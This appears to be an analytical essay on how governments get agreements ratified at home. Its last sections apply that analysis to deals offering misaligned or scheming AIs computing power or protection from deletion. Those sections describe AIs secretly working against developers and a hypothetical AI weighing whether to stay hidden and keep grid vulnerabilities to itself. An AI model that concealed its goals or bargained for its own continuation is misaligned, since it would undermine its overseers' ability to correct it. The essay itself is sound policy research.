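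In the 33 opinion polls published during the campaign, support for Yes rose by about 10 points after the closure was announced. The baseline for that comparison is weak, because pollsters had less than two days to interview people between the announcement of the referendum and the closure. In the researchers' own survey, 21 percent said the closure had changed their voting intention. About 12 percent of all voters had moved to Yes, 5 percent had become undecided, and 4 percent had moved to No. Those who had changed their minds were about 20 points less likely to expect new negotiations.

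The researchers had also run an experiment shortly before the campaign, randomly assigning people to read warnings about the consequences of a default. Warnings from foreign policymakers made respondents more willing to repay the debt, although the effect depended on whom the policymaker represented. Because of the random assignment, the experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but it measured attitudes to the debt, not votes in the referendum.

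Despite the pressure, 61 percent voted No. Both campaigns had been partly right about what would follow. Negotiations resumed and Greece kept the euro, but within about a week Tsipras accepted a third bailout on terms widely seen as harsher than those voters had rejected. The No vote showed that Greeks opposed the creditors' terms, but it gave Tsipras little leverage because leaving the euro would still have been just as damaging for Greece.

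### Deals that fail when the public finds out

Putnam counts public opinion among the possible ratifiers of an agreement, even when nobody holds a vote. The secret arms-for-hostages deal became subject to this informal ratification when it was disclosed. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly supplied missiles to Iran, hoping Iran would persuade militants in Lebanon to release American hostages. The administration had publicly said it would not bargain with hostage-takers and had urged other governments not to arm Iran.

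A Lebanese magazine revealed the contacts on 3 November 1986, after Iranian opponents of the policy leaked them. Later that month Reagan said there would be no more arms sales, and one poll found that his approval rating had fallen from 67 to 46 percent. Public anger was only part of the problem, because the administration had also kept the sales from Congress and diverted some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. But the plan depended on secrecy, and anyone who knew about it could stop it by talking to a journalist.

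Secret agreements can survive if the government carries them out before anyone objects. To help settle the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President John F. Kennedy privately promised the Soviet Union that he would remove American missiles from Turkey. He had removed them by the following April, and the promise stayed secret for years. Secret deals attract the most attention when they fail, so the successful ones are easy to overlook. Opponents have far more time to discover a promise that takes many years to carry out.

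Informal ratification has no fixed date or required majority, so negotiators have to guess whether the public will tolerate an agreement. They may abandon one that people would have accepted, or conclude one that collapses when people hear of it. Opinion polls help less than they seem to. In Colombia, the agreement had already been published when eight polls were taken in the five weeks before the referendum. All eight put Yes ahead, but voters rejected the agreement.

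## How do negotiators get agreements past opponents at home?

A government that needs votes in a legislature can find out which members are undecided and offer each of them something, which a government facing a referendum can't do with voters. It can also recruit people the undecided members trust, change the rules of the vote, or choose a form of agreement that doesn't need a vote. American presidents have tried all these methods.

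### Sixty-eight votes for the Panama Canal treaties

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1978 Panama Canal Treaties*, Theodore Roosevelt first negotiated the right to build the Panama Canal with Colombia, which then included Panama, but the Colombian Senate rejected the treaty. Roosevelt encouraged Panamanian separatists to revolt and made a deal with their new government in 1903. A 1967 treaty that would have replaced the 1903 deal failed in Panama, according to ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats.

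In September 1977, Carter and Torrijos signed two treaties. The Panama Canal Treaty would hand over the canal by the end of 1999. The Neutrality Treaty gave the United States a permanent right to keep the canal open to ships of every country. A poll that month found that 23 percent of Americans supported the treaties and 50 percent opposed them.

Carter needed 67 senators to approve the Panama Canal treaties, so he let senators revise the text and even negotiate with Panama. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, held talks with Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos. Baker and Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, then won approval for two amendments. These gave the United States an explicit right to use force to keep the canal open after 2000 and let American ships go first in a crisis. Both points came from an earlier memorandum of understanding, so Torrijos conceded less than if he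 had accepted new demands.

The Senate rejected 77 other amendments, most of them designed to make Panama refuse the treaty. But it accepted a condition from Dennis DeConcini that nearly made Panama refuse it anyway. DeConcini, a Democrat from conservative Arizona, wanted wording that would make his vote easier to defend at home, according to the blog Fascinating Politics' *Jimmy Carter's Most Controversial Achievement*. His condition let either country take military action to reopen the canal if it closed or anyone interfered with its operations. The Senate adopted it by 75 votes to 23 on 16 March 1978 (Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 700*), and approved the Neutrality Treaty by 68 to 32 the same day.

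Panamanians had approved the treaties in a plebiscite in October 1977, before the Senate added its conditions. Torrijos now had to defend a treaty that seemed to let American troops intervene in his country. In April the Senate tried to reassure him with a reservation to the second treaty, stating that the United States would claim no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs (Voteview, *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 752*). DeConcini's condition remained, so each government could emphasize the wording it preferred to its own public. The second treaty also passed by 68 to 32.

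Some senators asked for favours unrelated to the canal. RealClearWorld's *History's Perspective on the Panama Canal Treaties* (2018) describes "last-minute horse trading", and press reports at the time mentioned help for farmers and federal purchases of copper, which Arizona mined. It is hard to show that any particular vote depended on a favour. But the treaties would have failed if two supporters had changed sides, so every wavering senator had a strong bargaining position.

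Favours did not work on everyone. Edward Zorinsky of Nebraska told Carter that he personally leaned towards the treaties but would vote for them only if the administration persuaded Nebraskans. It did not, and he voted no.

After the Senate approved the treaties, Congress still had to pass a bill to pay for carrying them out. Members of the House, who have no vote on treaties, used the bill to show their anger and rejected the first compromise version. They passed a later one after Carter lobbied them with help from Henry Kissinger and other prominent Republicans.

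Carter believed that some members of Congress lost their careers over the canal. Frank Church of Idaho, who helped lead the campaign for the treaties, lost his seat in 1980 by less than one percentage point, and Baker lost the Republican presidential nomination the same year. But 1980 was a bad year for Democrats, and Baker was running against Ronald Reagan, so the canal vote was at most one cause of either defeat.

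Rejecting the treaties might have had much worse consequences than senators knew. In *Giving Away The Canal*, Carter recalls that Torrijos revealed after the vote that he had ordered his National Guard to attack and blow up the canal if the Senate voted no. Senators who thought rejection would preserve American control of the canal may have been wrong.

### The generals' conditions in 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. Many senators wanted to know what the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought of the treaty.

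The chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government adopted four safeguards. It had to keep testing underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and improve its ability to detect other countries' tests. President Kennedy promised the Senate in writing that he would do all this. On 24 September, seven weeks after the signing, senators approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) also describes Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, as a crucial endorser.

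Unlike DeConcini's condition, the safeguards did not need the other side's consent, because they concerned activities the treaty did not restrict. But they reduced what the treaty achieved. After the treaty, the United States conducted more than 700 underground tests before it stopped in 1992, far more than all its earlier tests combined. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons.

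### Why a paid endorsement can still be convincing

Kreps and colleagues explain why senators may have good reason to trust a colleague's support for a treaty, even if he gave it only after the president agreed to spend more on defence.

In the model, the president knows whether the foreign government will keep an arms treaty, but most senators don't. Each politician cares about the resources left after military spending and about the country's share of the two sides' total military strength. Hawks give more weight to that share than doves do.

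Suppose each country spends 20 percent of its resources on its military, and a treaty would cut this to 10 percent. If both comply, each saves 10 percent of its resources and the balance of power does not change. If only the home country complies, it saves the same amount, but its share of total military strength falls from a half to a third. The table shows what each politician would gain or lose relative to no treaty.

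| | Weight on military share | Both countries cut | Only the home country cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 50 | +10 | about +2 |
| Undecided senator | 120 | +10 | −10 |
| Hawkish president | 150 | +10 | −15 |

The dovish president gains even if the other country cheats, so the undecided senator can't tell from his signature whether it will comply. If the senator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will, he expects to lose 2 points and votes no. A hawkish president would sign the same treaty only if he knew that the other country would comply, so if he signs, the senator can safely vote yes.

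The dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who has seen the same intelligence. Suppose this senator has the same preferences as the hawkish president, but belongs to the opposition and would value a defeat for the president at 12 points. He needs a payment of only 2 points to support a treaty that the other country will keep, but 27 to support one that it will break, which is far more than the dovish president would gain. Senators who see that he accepted a payment of 2 can therefore conclude that the treaty is safe.

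Kreps and colleagues call the extra payment a "ratification premium". It is usually military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. A senator who vouched for an arms treaty in return for a new dam would be much less convincing than one who did so in return for military spending.

### SALT II and New START

Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of arms agreements. In each pair, a Republican president negotiated the first agreement and a Democrat the second.

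Richard Nixon signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972. He promised the Joint Chiefs a new submarine and a new bomber. Kissinger later said the administration had been determined to build both anyway. The Senate approved both parts of SALT I by 88 votes to 2.

Carter had more trouble with SALT II, which he signed in June 1979. He had cancelled the B-1 bomber, and many senators thought he was weak on defence. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters, offered to support the treaty if Carter raised defence spending by at least 4 to 5 percent in real terms. Carter, who had asked for 3 percent, resisted in public for months before announcing an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to stop considering the treaty.

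The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August. Nobody can test that claim, but if he is right, Carter lost the treaty because he was slow to meet Nunn's demands.

George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,700 to 2,200 and added no new inspections. Some Democrats called it flimsy, but the Senate approved it 95 to 0. New START, which Barack Obama signed in April 2010, capped them at 1,550 and included an inspection system. Based on the terms alone, Kreps and colleagues would have expected it to pass just as easily.

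American negotiators had tried to satisfy senators in the text of New START. The treaty requires the two countries to exchange telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, from up to five launches a year. None of the treaty's limits depended on this information. The Americans reportedly wanted the provision because an earlier treaty had required such exchanges and senators would have objected to losing them. Kreps and colleagues point out that this method is weak because a senator can't credibly promise to make no further demands once the president has signed.

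Jon Kyl, who had organised opposition to the test ban in 1999, became the Republicans' unofficial negotiator on New START. Administration officials contacted him at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he also promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons and the facilities that make them. He raised the sum to about $85 billion after Republicans gained seats in the November elections.

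Kyl refused to support the treaty anyway. Obama kept the spending promise and used it to win over Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee. He also collected endorsements from Republican former secretaries of state. On 22 December, thirteen Republicans voted yes and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed with 97 senators voting.

Russia does not seem to have objected to the extra spending. Congress had to approve the money each year and did not always provide the full amount. For 2012, Obama requested $7.6 billion for nuclear weapons work and Congress provided about $7.2 billion. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The modernisation programme continues, though a later president might have started much of that work without the treaty.

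### Do hawks get agreements ratified more easily?

These cases support the saying that only Nixon, a committed anti-communist, could go to China. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove could have gone too, but would have had to concede more to win support at home. Since 1945, Republican presidents have signed more arms treaties with Moscow than Democratic presidents have and won larger Senate majorities for them, but the share of treaties ratified does not differ significantly by party.

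Two pairs of treaties aren't enough to fully separate the effect of the president's reputation from other causes. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan during the debate on SALT II, and Russia had fought a war with Georgia less than two years before New START. The Republican presidents' large majorities also have a simpler explanation. Most opponents of a hawkish president are doves, who would rather have a modest arms treaty than none, while a dovish president's opponents may prefer no treaty. Hawkish presidents could therefore win more votes even if every senator knew exactly how the other country would behave.

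Leaders also need the foreign government to cooperate, not just approval at home. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) presents a model in which a moderate from the more hawkish party is the most likely leader to start cooperating with a distrusted rival if continued conflict is damaging. In this model, cooperation lasts longest if a hawk began it, but doves are better at getting the rival to cooperate in the short run. Mattes and Weeks (2022) similarly argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that foreign distrust of hawks could offset the advantage hawks have at home. Clare (2014) argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that a foreign government may even concede more to a dove because it fears that a hawk will take over.

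Elections may determine which effect matters more. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, points out that Reagan and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, both hawks, made peace with two doves, Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat respectively. Reagan and Begin had to convince voters, who knew less about the rival than their leaders did. Gorbachev and Sadat faced little electoral pressure, so they could act on their wish for peace. Goldfien expects hawks to have no special credibility with a dictator's inner circle, because its members are often well informed. But both of his main cases pair a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, so they can't show how often other combinations succeed.

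A hawk may also turn down a deal that he could get ratified. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, illustrate this with three possible deals, in which the home country concedes nothing, one-third or two-thirds of what is in dispute. A leader's payoff is the value he places on having a deal minus the square of the fraction conceded. The hawk values a deal at 1/4 and the dove at 1/2.

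| | Concede nothing | Concede one-third | Concede two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk's payoff | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| Dove's payoff | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The hawk would rather have no deal than concede two-thirds. If the country has already agreed to that concession, he can credibly threaten to leave the deal after the election and force the other side to accept no concession at all. The dove can't make that threat because he prefers even the worst deal to none. Voters who look ahead therefore have a reason to elect the hawk.

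The middle deal removes this advantage, because both leaders would keep it. A hawk who cares mostly about winning the election will therefore reject it beforehand, even though he and his country would both gain from it. If there is no deal by election day, he can still tell voters he would get better terms than the dove. The model doesn't show how often leaders reason this way, but it suggests that counting the treaties hawks signed may overstate their usefulness as peacemakers, because it leaves out the deals they refused.

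### A vote without amendments

In the Kennedy Round, American negotiators had authority from Congress to cut many tariffs by up to half, but not to abolish the American Selling Price rule. In 1966 the Senate passed a resolution warning them not to exceed their powers, so they put the rule's abolition into a separate agreement. Under that agreement, European governments would make additional cuts to their chemical tariffs only if Congress repealed the rule.

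Congress refused, so the additional cuts never took effect. The main tariff cuts still went ahead because the risky promise was in a separate agreement. But other governments now had good reason to doubt American promises on anything except tariffs.

The Trade Act of 1974 tried to solve this problem by creating the fast-track procedure. The president had to consult Congress and give 90 days' notice before concluding a trade agreement. In return, both houses would vote on the bill needed to carry out the agreement within a fixed period and without amendments.

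An example shows why it matters whether legislators can amend an agreement. Suppose a trade agreement cuts five tariffs, each protecting an industry in a different 20 of a country's 100 districts. A cut leaves each of those 20 districts 3 points worse off and every other district 1 point better off. The whole package leaves every district 1 point better off, so it passes unanimously in a yes-or-no vote.

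If amendments are allowed, members from three of the five groups can agree to protect their own industries and keep only the other two tariff cuts. They have a majority, and each of their 60 districts gains 2 points. But the foreign government then gets two cuts instead of five and may cancel the agreement.

The procedure worked well the first time. In July 1979 the House approved the results of the next trade round by 395 votes to 7, and the Senate approved them by 90 to 4. The same law abolished the American Selling Price, twelve years after the Kennedy Round ended.

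Congress still had influence because its committees helped officials write the bill before the president formally submitted it, when the committees could still change it. Among other things, members of Congress wanted tougher enforcement of the rules against unfairly cheap imports. The Carter administration moved this work from the Treasury to the Commerce Department, which the members expected to be more sympathetic to American industry.

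Either house can also change the rule. In April 2008, President Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia against the wishes of the House's Democratic leaders, and the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable. Congress approved the agreement only in October 2011, after Colombia promised to do more to protect trade unionists. Congress also renewed aid for American workers who lose their jobs to imports.

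### How Paris avoided the Senate

Obama did not expect 67 senators to approve a new climate treaty, so his negotiators wanted an agreement that he could join without a Senate vote. The Senate had approved a framework convention on climate change in 1992, and the administration argued that the president could accept a follow-up agreement on his own authority if its emission targets were not legally binding.

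The Paris Agreement of December 2015 requires each country to submit an emissions target every five years and report on its progress, but creates no legal duty to meet the target. On the last day of negotiations, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. The United States insisted on "should", and conference officials made the change as a technical correction.

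The agreement took effect in less than eleven months, whereas Kyoto had taken more than seven years. But when a president joins an agreement on their own authority, a later president can withdraw the same way. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw. Countries could not give notice during the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so the United States did not leave until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left a year later.

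The waiting period kept the United States a member for almost all of Trump's first term. That had little effect on emissions, because his administration had no legal duty to pursue Obama's target.

### The letter to Iran

In 2015, the United States and five other powers negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Obama planned to treat the result as a political commitment, which would not need Senate approval.

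On 9 March, during the talks, 47 Republican senators published a letter to Iran's leaders. They explained that Congress had not approved the deal, that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen", and that future Congresses could change its terms. Iran's foreign minister dismissed the letter as propaganda and said that revoking the deal would violate international law.

Congress still wanted a role, and in May it passed a law written by Corker that gave it time to review the deal. Opponents can normally block a treaty with 34 Senate votes. Under this law, they had to pass a resolution of disapproval and then override Obama's veto with two-thirds of both houses, so 34 senators were enough to save the deal. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two fewer than needed, so it never reached Obama.

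Iran carried out some of the hardest parts of the deal first. By January 2016 it had removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The other powers then lifted many of their sanctions. Iran couldn't quickly recover the uranium it had given up, but an American president could restore US sanctions with a signature. Trump did this in May 2018, when he withdrew from the deal, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

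The 47 senators had correctly warned Iran that a future president might withdraw from the agreement. Melnick and Smith argue that the negotiations and the American withdrawal strengthened hardliners in Iran. Voters there elected Ebrahim Raisi president in 2021 after he had demanded more relief from sanctions. Each government then faced a tougher negotiating partner, and the talks to revive the agreement failed.

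### Would a Senate vote have made the agreements last?

The table compares how quickly the United States accepted several agreements and what happened to them afterwards. It also includes the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Nobody signed the Iran deal, so its time runs from the announcement to the end of Congress's review.

| Agreement | American approval | Time from signing | Later history |
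|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Senate, 80–19 | 7 weeks | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Senate, 88–2 | 10 weeks | United States left in 2002 |
| Panama Canal treaties, 1977 | Senate, 68–32 | 7 months | Canal handed over in 1999 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Senate, 93–5 | Under 6 months | United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Senate, 71–26 | 8 months | Expired in 2026 |
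| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | President, after review by Congress | 2 months | United States left in 2018 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | President | 4 months | United States left in 2020 and 2026 |

By bypassing the Senate on the Paris Agreement, Obama mainly avoided a vote that he would probably have lost. He saved less time than one might expect. Senators approved two of the treaties within ten weeks, less time than Obama took to accept the Paris Agreement.

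The treaties generally lasted longer, but their legal form may not be the main reason. Presidents left two of them without asking the Senate, just as Trump left the Iran deal, and he could still have left it if the Senate had narrowly approved it. A treaty that can win 67 votes normally has support in both parties, so a new president has less reason to abandon it.

An agreement is safer once a government has done something that its successors can't easily reverse. Panama has controlled the canal since 31 December 1999. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that his administration would reclaim it, but he did little to pursue this over the following year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

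## Who would have to approve a deal with an AI?

An AI system is neither a state nor an international organisation, so it cannot make a treaty. A deal with one would need another legal form, and that form would determine who had to approve it.

The table compares five ways people in the United States could promise a misaligned AI benefits such as computing power or protection from deletion.

| Form | What it could offer | Who must consent | How it could fail |
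|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise or contract | Money, computing power, a stored copy of the AI | Managers, and the board or investors for large sums | Bankruptcy, new owners, a government order |
| Executive policy | Time on government computers, orders to agencies not to delete the AI | The president, and Congress for new money | A court ruling, an empty budget, the next president |
| Statute | Rights to own property and sue, public funding | Both houses of Congress and normally the president | A court ruling, repeal, refusal of later funds |
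| Treaty among states | The same terms in several countries | Two-thirds of the Senate, and ratifiers in every other country | Rejection, withdrawal, no law to carry it out |
| Constitutional amendment | Protection that Congress cannot repeal | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 states | Refusal by 13 states, weak enforcement, a later amendment |

### A company's promise

The company that owns an AI can make an offer fastest. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, and in one version offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000 without needing a legislature's permission.

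A larger promise would involve more people. A board and investors might have to approve spending billions on computers for an AI's own use, and a company that rents its data centres would need the owners' cooperation. No company can promise that the government won't order a shutdown. Outside researchers can promise even less, because they control neither the AI's training nor the machines it runs on.

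The AI also has no legal remedy if the company breaks its promise. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law treats AI systems as their owners' property. An AI cannot enforce a contract, and its owner may delete it or take whatever it earns.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI. (Schemers are AIs that secretly work against their developers.) The company would donate money set aside for a particular AI, and the AI and the trustees would decide together how to spend it, perhaps on computing power or a cause the AI favours. The AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation instead of the company. The researchers say it may be hard to bind the trustees by law, so they would also look for trustees who care about the mission.

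*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo 2025) relies on individuals whom the AI trusts. Nardo credits the core idea to the law professor Gabriel Weil. Each individual would sign a contract with the company and publicly recommend that AIs work for it. The company would pay these people if the AI behaved as agreed and wanted the money spent in an acceptable way, and they would promise the AI to spend it as the AI asked. A court could make the company pay them, but no law would make them keep their promise to the AI. Nardo expects an AI would want to spread this risk among people in several countries.

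Both proposals rely on courts to enforce trustees' duties or a company's contracts. Both are meant to work without new legislation, and neither covers in much detail what a legislature might do. Redwood Research's trustees could not do anything illegal, so a legislature could stop the payments by outlawing them. It would have time, because Redwood expects most of the money to stay in escrow until society has adjusted to advanced AI and people can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

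The company might also go bankrupt during the wait. A bankruptcy court could let it abandon Nardo's contracts, and the people who signed them would then have to compete with other creditors for whatever was left. Money the company had already given to a foundation would be safer.

In replies to Nardo, Stephen Fowler said he suspected, but could not prove, that any major government would find the whole approach unpalatable, and Josh Snider thought that if a company broke its contract, an AI takeover would probably happen before the courts could settle the dispute.

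A company could also adopt a general policy of honesty towards AIs. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is meant to let AI models trust a company when it makes a genuine offer. Only the company has to approve such a policy, so it could drop the policy on its own.

### What a president could promise

Without a vote in Congress, a president could order federal agencies not to delete an AI and could give it time on government computers. But officials may not spend money that Congress has not provided, and most large data centres belong to private companies.

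In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no power to do this without authority from Congress. A president who took over private data centres to supply an AI would risk the same ruling unless an existing law allowed it.

The next president could also cancel the promise. Joe Biden issued his main executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. An AI that had already given useful information in return for a promise made by executive order could not take the information back.

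### Rights granted by statute

Salib and Goldstein want legislation that would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, although nobody thinks corporations are conscious.

Their case rests on a simple game. If humans and an AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more points by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would prefer peace.

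A contract not to attack would not solve this, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. Suppose each trade earns each side 3 points, while attacking could win a side 5,000. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have won by attacking, so both do better by continuing to trade.

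This argument also applies to later legislatures. An AI should expect them to eventually repeal a right not to be deleted, because it burdens humans and gives them little in return. They have less reason to repeal an AI's right to trade, because humans would lose the profit they make from it.

But the simple calculation leaves out the chance that legislators will repeal the law anyway. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of repeal each year, and the AI expects to earn nothing after repeal. It can then expect about ten years of trade, so it needs roughly 167 trades a year to earn 5,000 points. With 100 trades a year, it can expect only 3,000. These numbers are illustrative, but the risk of repeal matters more if trade is slow or brings small gains.

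Salib and Goldstein argue that governments have good reason to respect outsiders' property. Foreign companies and most non-citizens cannot vote in American elections, yet governments seldom tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because governments would then lose the benefits of dealing with them.

One of their own historical examples is less reassuring. They quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. The seizures stifled trade, but the king and the nobility could do little to stop them. A powerful group can therefore gain by breaking a promise that benefits the country. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI might likewise support repeal even if the economy was growing.

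Congress can't prevent a later Congress from changing the law, but it can make the change expensive. In the 1980s, federal regulators promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting rules if they took over failing ones. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. An AI could rely on this principle only if it or a trustee could sue. Unless judges decided that the Constitution protected the AI, Congress might abolish the right to sue along with the promise.

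Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights before AIs become dangerous, because passing and adapting laws is slow and judges are unlikely to ignore what the law already says. They see little risk in granting the rights too early. If an AI did something terrible, they expect humans would unite against it and its rights would not stop them.

That expectation could help win votes for the law, but it also gives an AI reason to doubt the promise. Legislators will find it easier to approve rights they can revoke in an emergency, and an AI should value those rights less. An AI that had kept every agreement might still lose its rights because of something another AI did.

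### A treaty or an amendment

States could make a treaty among themselves that promised an AI certain treatment, without the AI being a party to it. This could be useful if copies of the AI ran in several countries, because one government's promise does not stop another from deleting them. Governments that kept the treaty could also put pressure on any that broke it.

Even if the Senate approved such a treaty, American courts might refuse to enforce it until Congress passed a law, as they did in the case of the Mexican prisoners in Texas. Ratifiers in any other country could also hold up the treaty if all the signatories had to join before it took effect.

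The AI would have no legal grounds to object if every government agreed to abandon the terms. Under the Vienna Convention, states that give another state an irrevocable right can't withdraw it without that state's consent, but this rule doesn't protect an AI.

An amendment to the US Constitution would protect the deal from repeal by ordinary legislation, and judges could not strike the amendment down for conflicting with the older text. But two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states would have to approve it. Thirteen states could block it, and in nearly every state a single chamber of the legislature could refuse ratification. The amendment that lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971 was ratified faster than any other, about 100 days after Congress proposed it, but it faced very little opposition.

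Even an amendment may not last or have much effect. The states ratified a ban on alcohol in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. The Fifteenth Amendment prohibited racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until Congress passed a strong enforcement law in 1965. An AI would still depend on officials willing to carry out the promise.

### Laws and rulings against AI personhood

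Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah forbade its government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing a company.

The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws are weak evidence of hostility to a deal. They cover animals and parts of nature as well as AI, and campaigners elsewhere had been seeking legal personhood for rivers and lakes. The laws also leave open some forms of agreement, such as one in which a company gives an AI computing power or human trustees hold money for its benefit.

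The states would be a more serious obstacle to Salib and Goldstein's plan. Contract, property and tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so an AI might have enforceable rights in some states but not others. Congress could probably override the states for business that crosses state lines, but it would have to do so explicitly.

American federal appeals courts refused to recognise an AI as an inventor in 2022 and as an author in 2025. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought both cases, and the courts read the patent and copyright laws as requiring a human. Neither case concerned contracts, but both support Salib and Goldstein's view that legislators would have to act first.

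In Europe, support for AI personhood has declined. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. The Commission did not propose the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament itself opposed legal personality for AI.

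A deal may not require the AI to have legal personhood. Transformer reports that Peter Salib wants AIs to have private law rights, while Alexa Pan, who studies deals at Redwood Research, thinks such rights would make deals easier to enforce but are not strictly required. Pan's view is more plausible for a quick exchange than for a long one, because a court has little left to enforce if a company pays for a piece of evidence on the day it receives it.

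### Where the likely ratifiers stand

The best available evidence about politicians and voters is indirect, because it concerns rules humans would make for AI rather than a deal with an AI. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, 38 percent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 percent supported a ban on developing it. Some people must have supported both, perhaps because they wanted nobody to build such a system but thought it should have rights if somebody did.

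Salib and Goldstein think voters would accept AI rights more readily to keep humans safe than out of concern for AIs. They point out that people have seldom granted rights out of kindness when it required sacrifice, as the treatment of factory-farmed animals shows. But some voters might be angrier about rewarding an AI for being dangerous.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* predicts that support for AI rights will grow, and suggests that supporters could join a coalition for keeping promises to AIs. According to Transformer, the idea of bargaining with AI is currently far outside mainstream politics.

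On 23 September 2026, seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to seek an AI safety agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They wanted common rules for testing, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways to check that both countries complied.

Seventeen senators signed the letter, which is half the 34 needed to block a treaty and 50 short of the 67 needed to approve one, though others may agree with it. We can't tell from the letter how they would vote on a deal with an AI. A senator who fears advanced AI might support a deal because it reduced the danger, or oppose it because it left a dangerous system running. Because the signatories insisted on verification, they would probably at least ask how anyone could check what the AI was doing.

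The White House and AI companies have shown they can reach an agreement quickly when it requires little of them. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". No legislature voted on it, and it is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements that the US government makes with companies when a foreign investment might threaten national security. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the one-page accord, the companies wrote only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. They promised more firmly that they "will" meet regularly and establish safety standards.

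The companies did not have to give up anything they could sell to sign this accord. A deal with an AI might require them to set aside computing power for years, and the president would have to defend that to Congress and the public. An accord with the same wording would also be of little use to the AI, because it could not hold anyone to what the companies "believe" they "should" do.

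## How would bargaining change if the other side were an AI?

An AI that received an offer would have to judge whether the people making it could get it approved. No legislature has voted on such a deal, so any account of the bargaining is an inference from how people bargain with each other. Putnam's theory is a good starting point because it allows for a negotiator who is sincere but can't get the deal ratified. Several of its other assumptions fit an AI less well.

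### When would an AI accept?

Suppose officials offer a misaligned AI computing power and protection from deletion if it admits that it is misaligned and shows them the weaknesses it has found in the power grid. The AI gains B if the ratifiers approve the deal. If it reveals this and the deal then fails, it loses L, because officials can retrain it and repair the grid. If it stays hidden instead, it expects to gain O.

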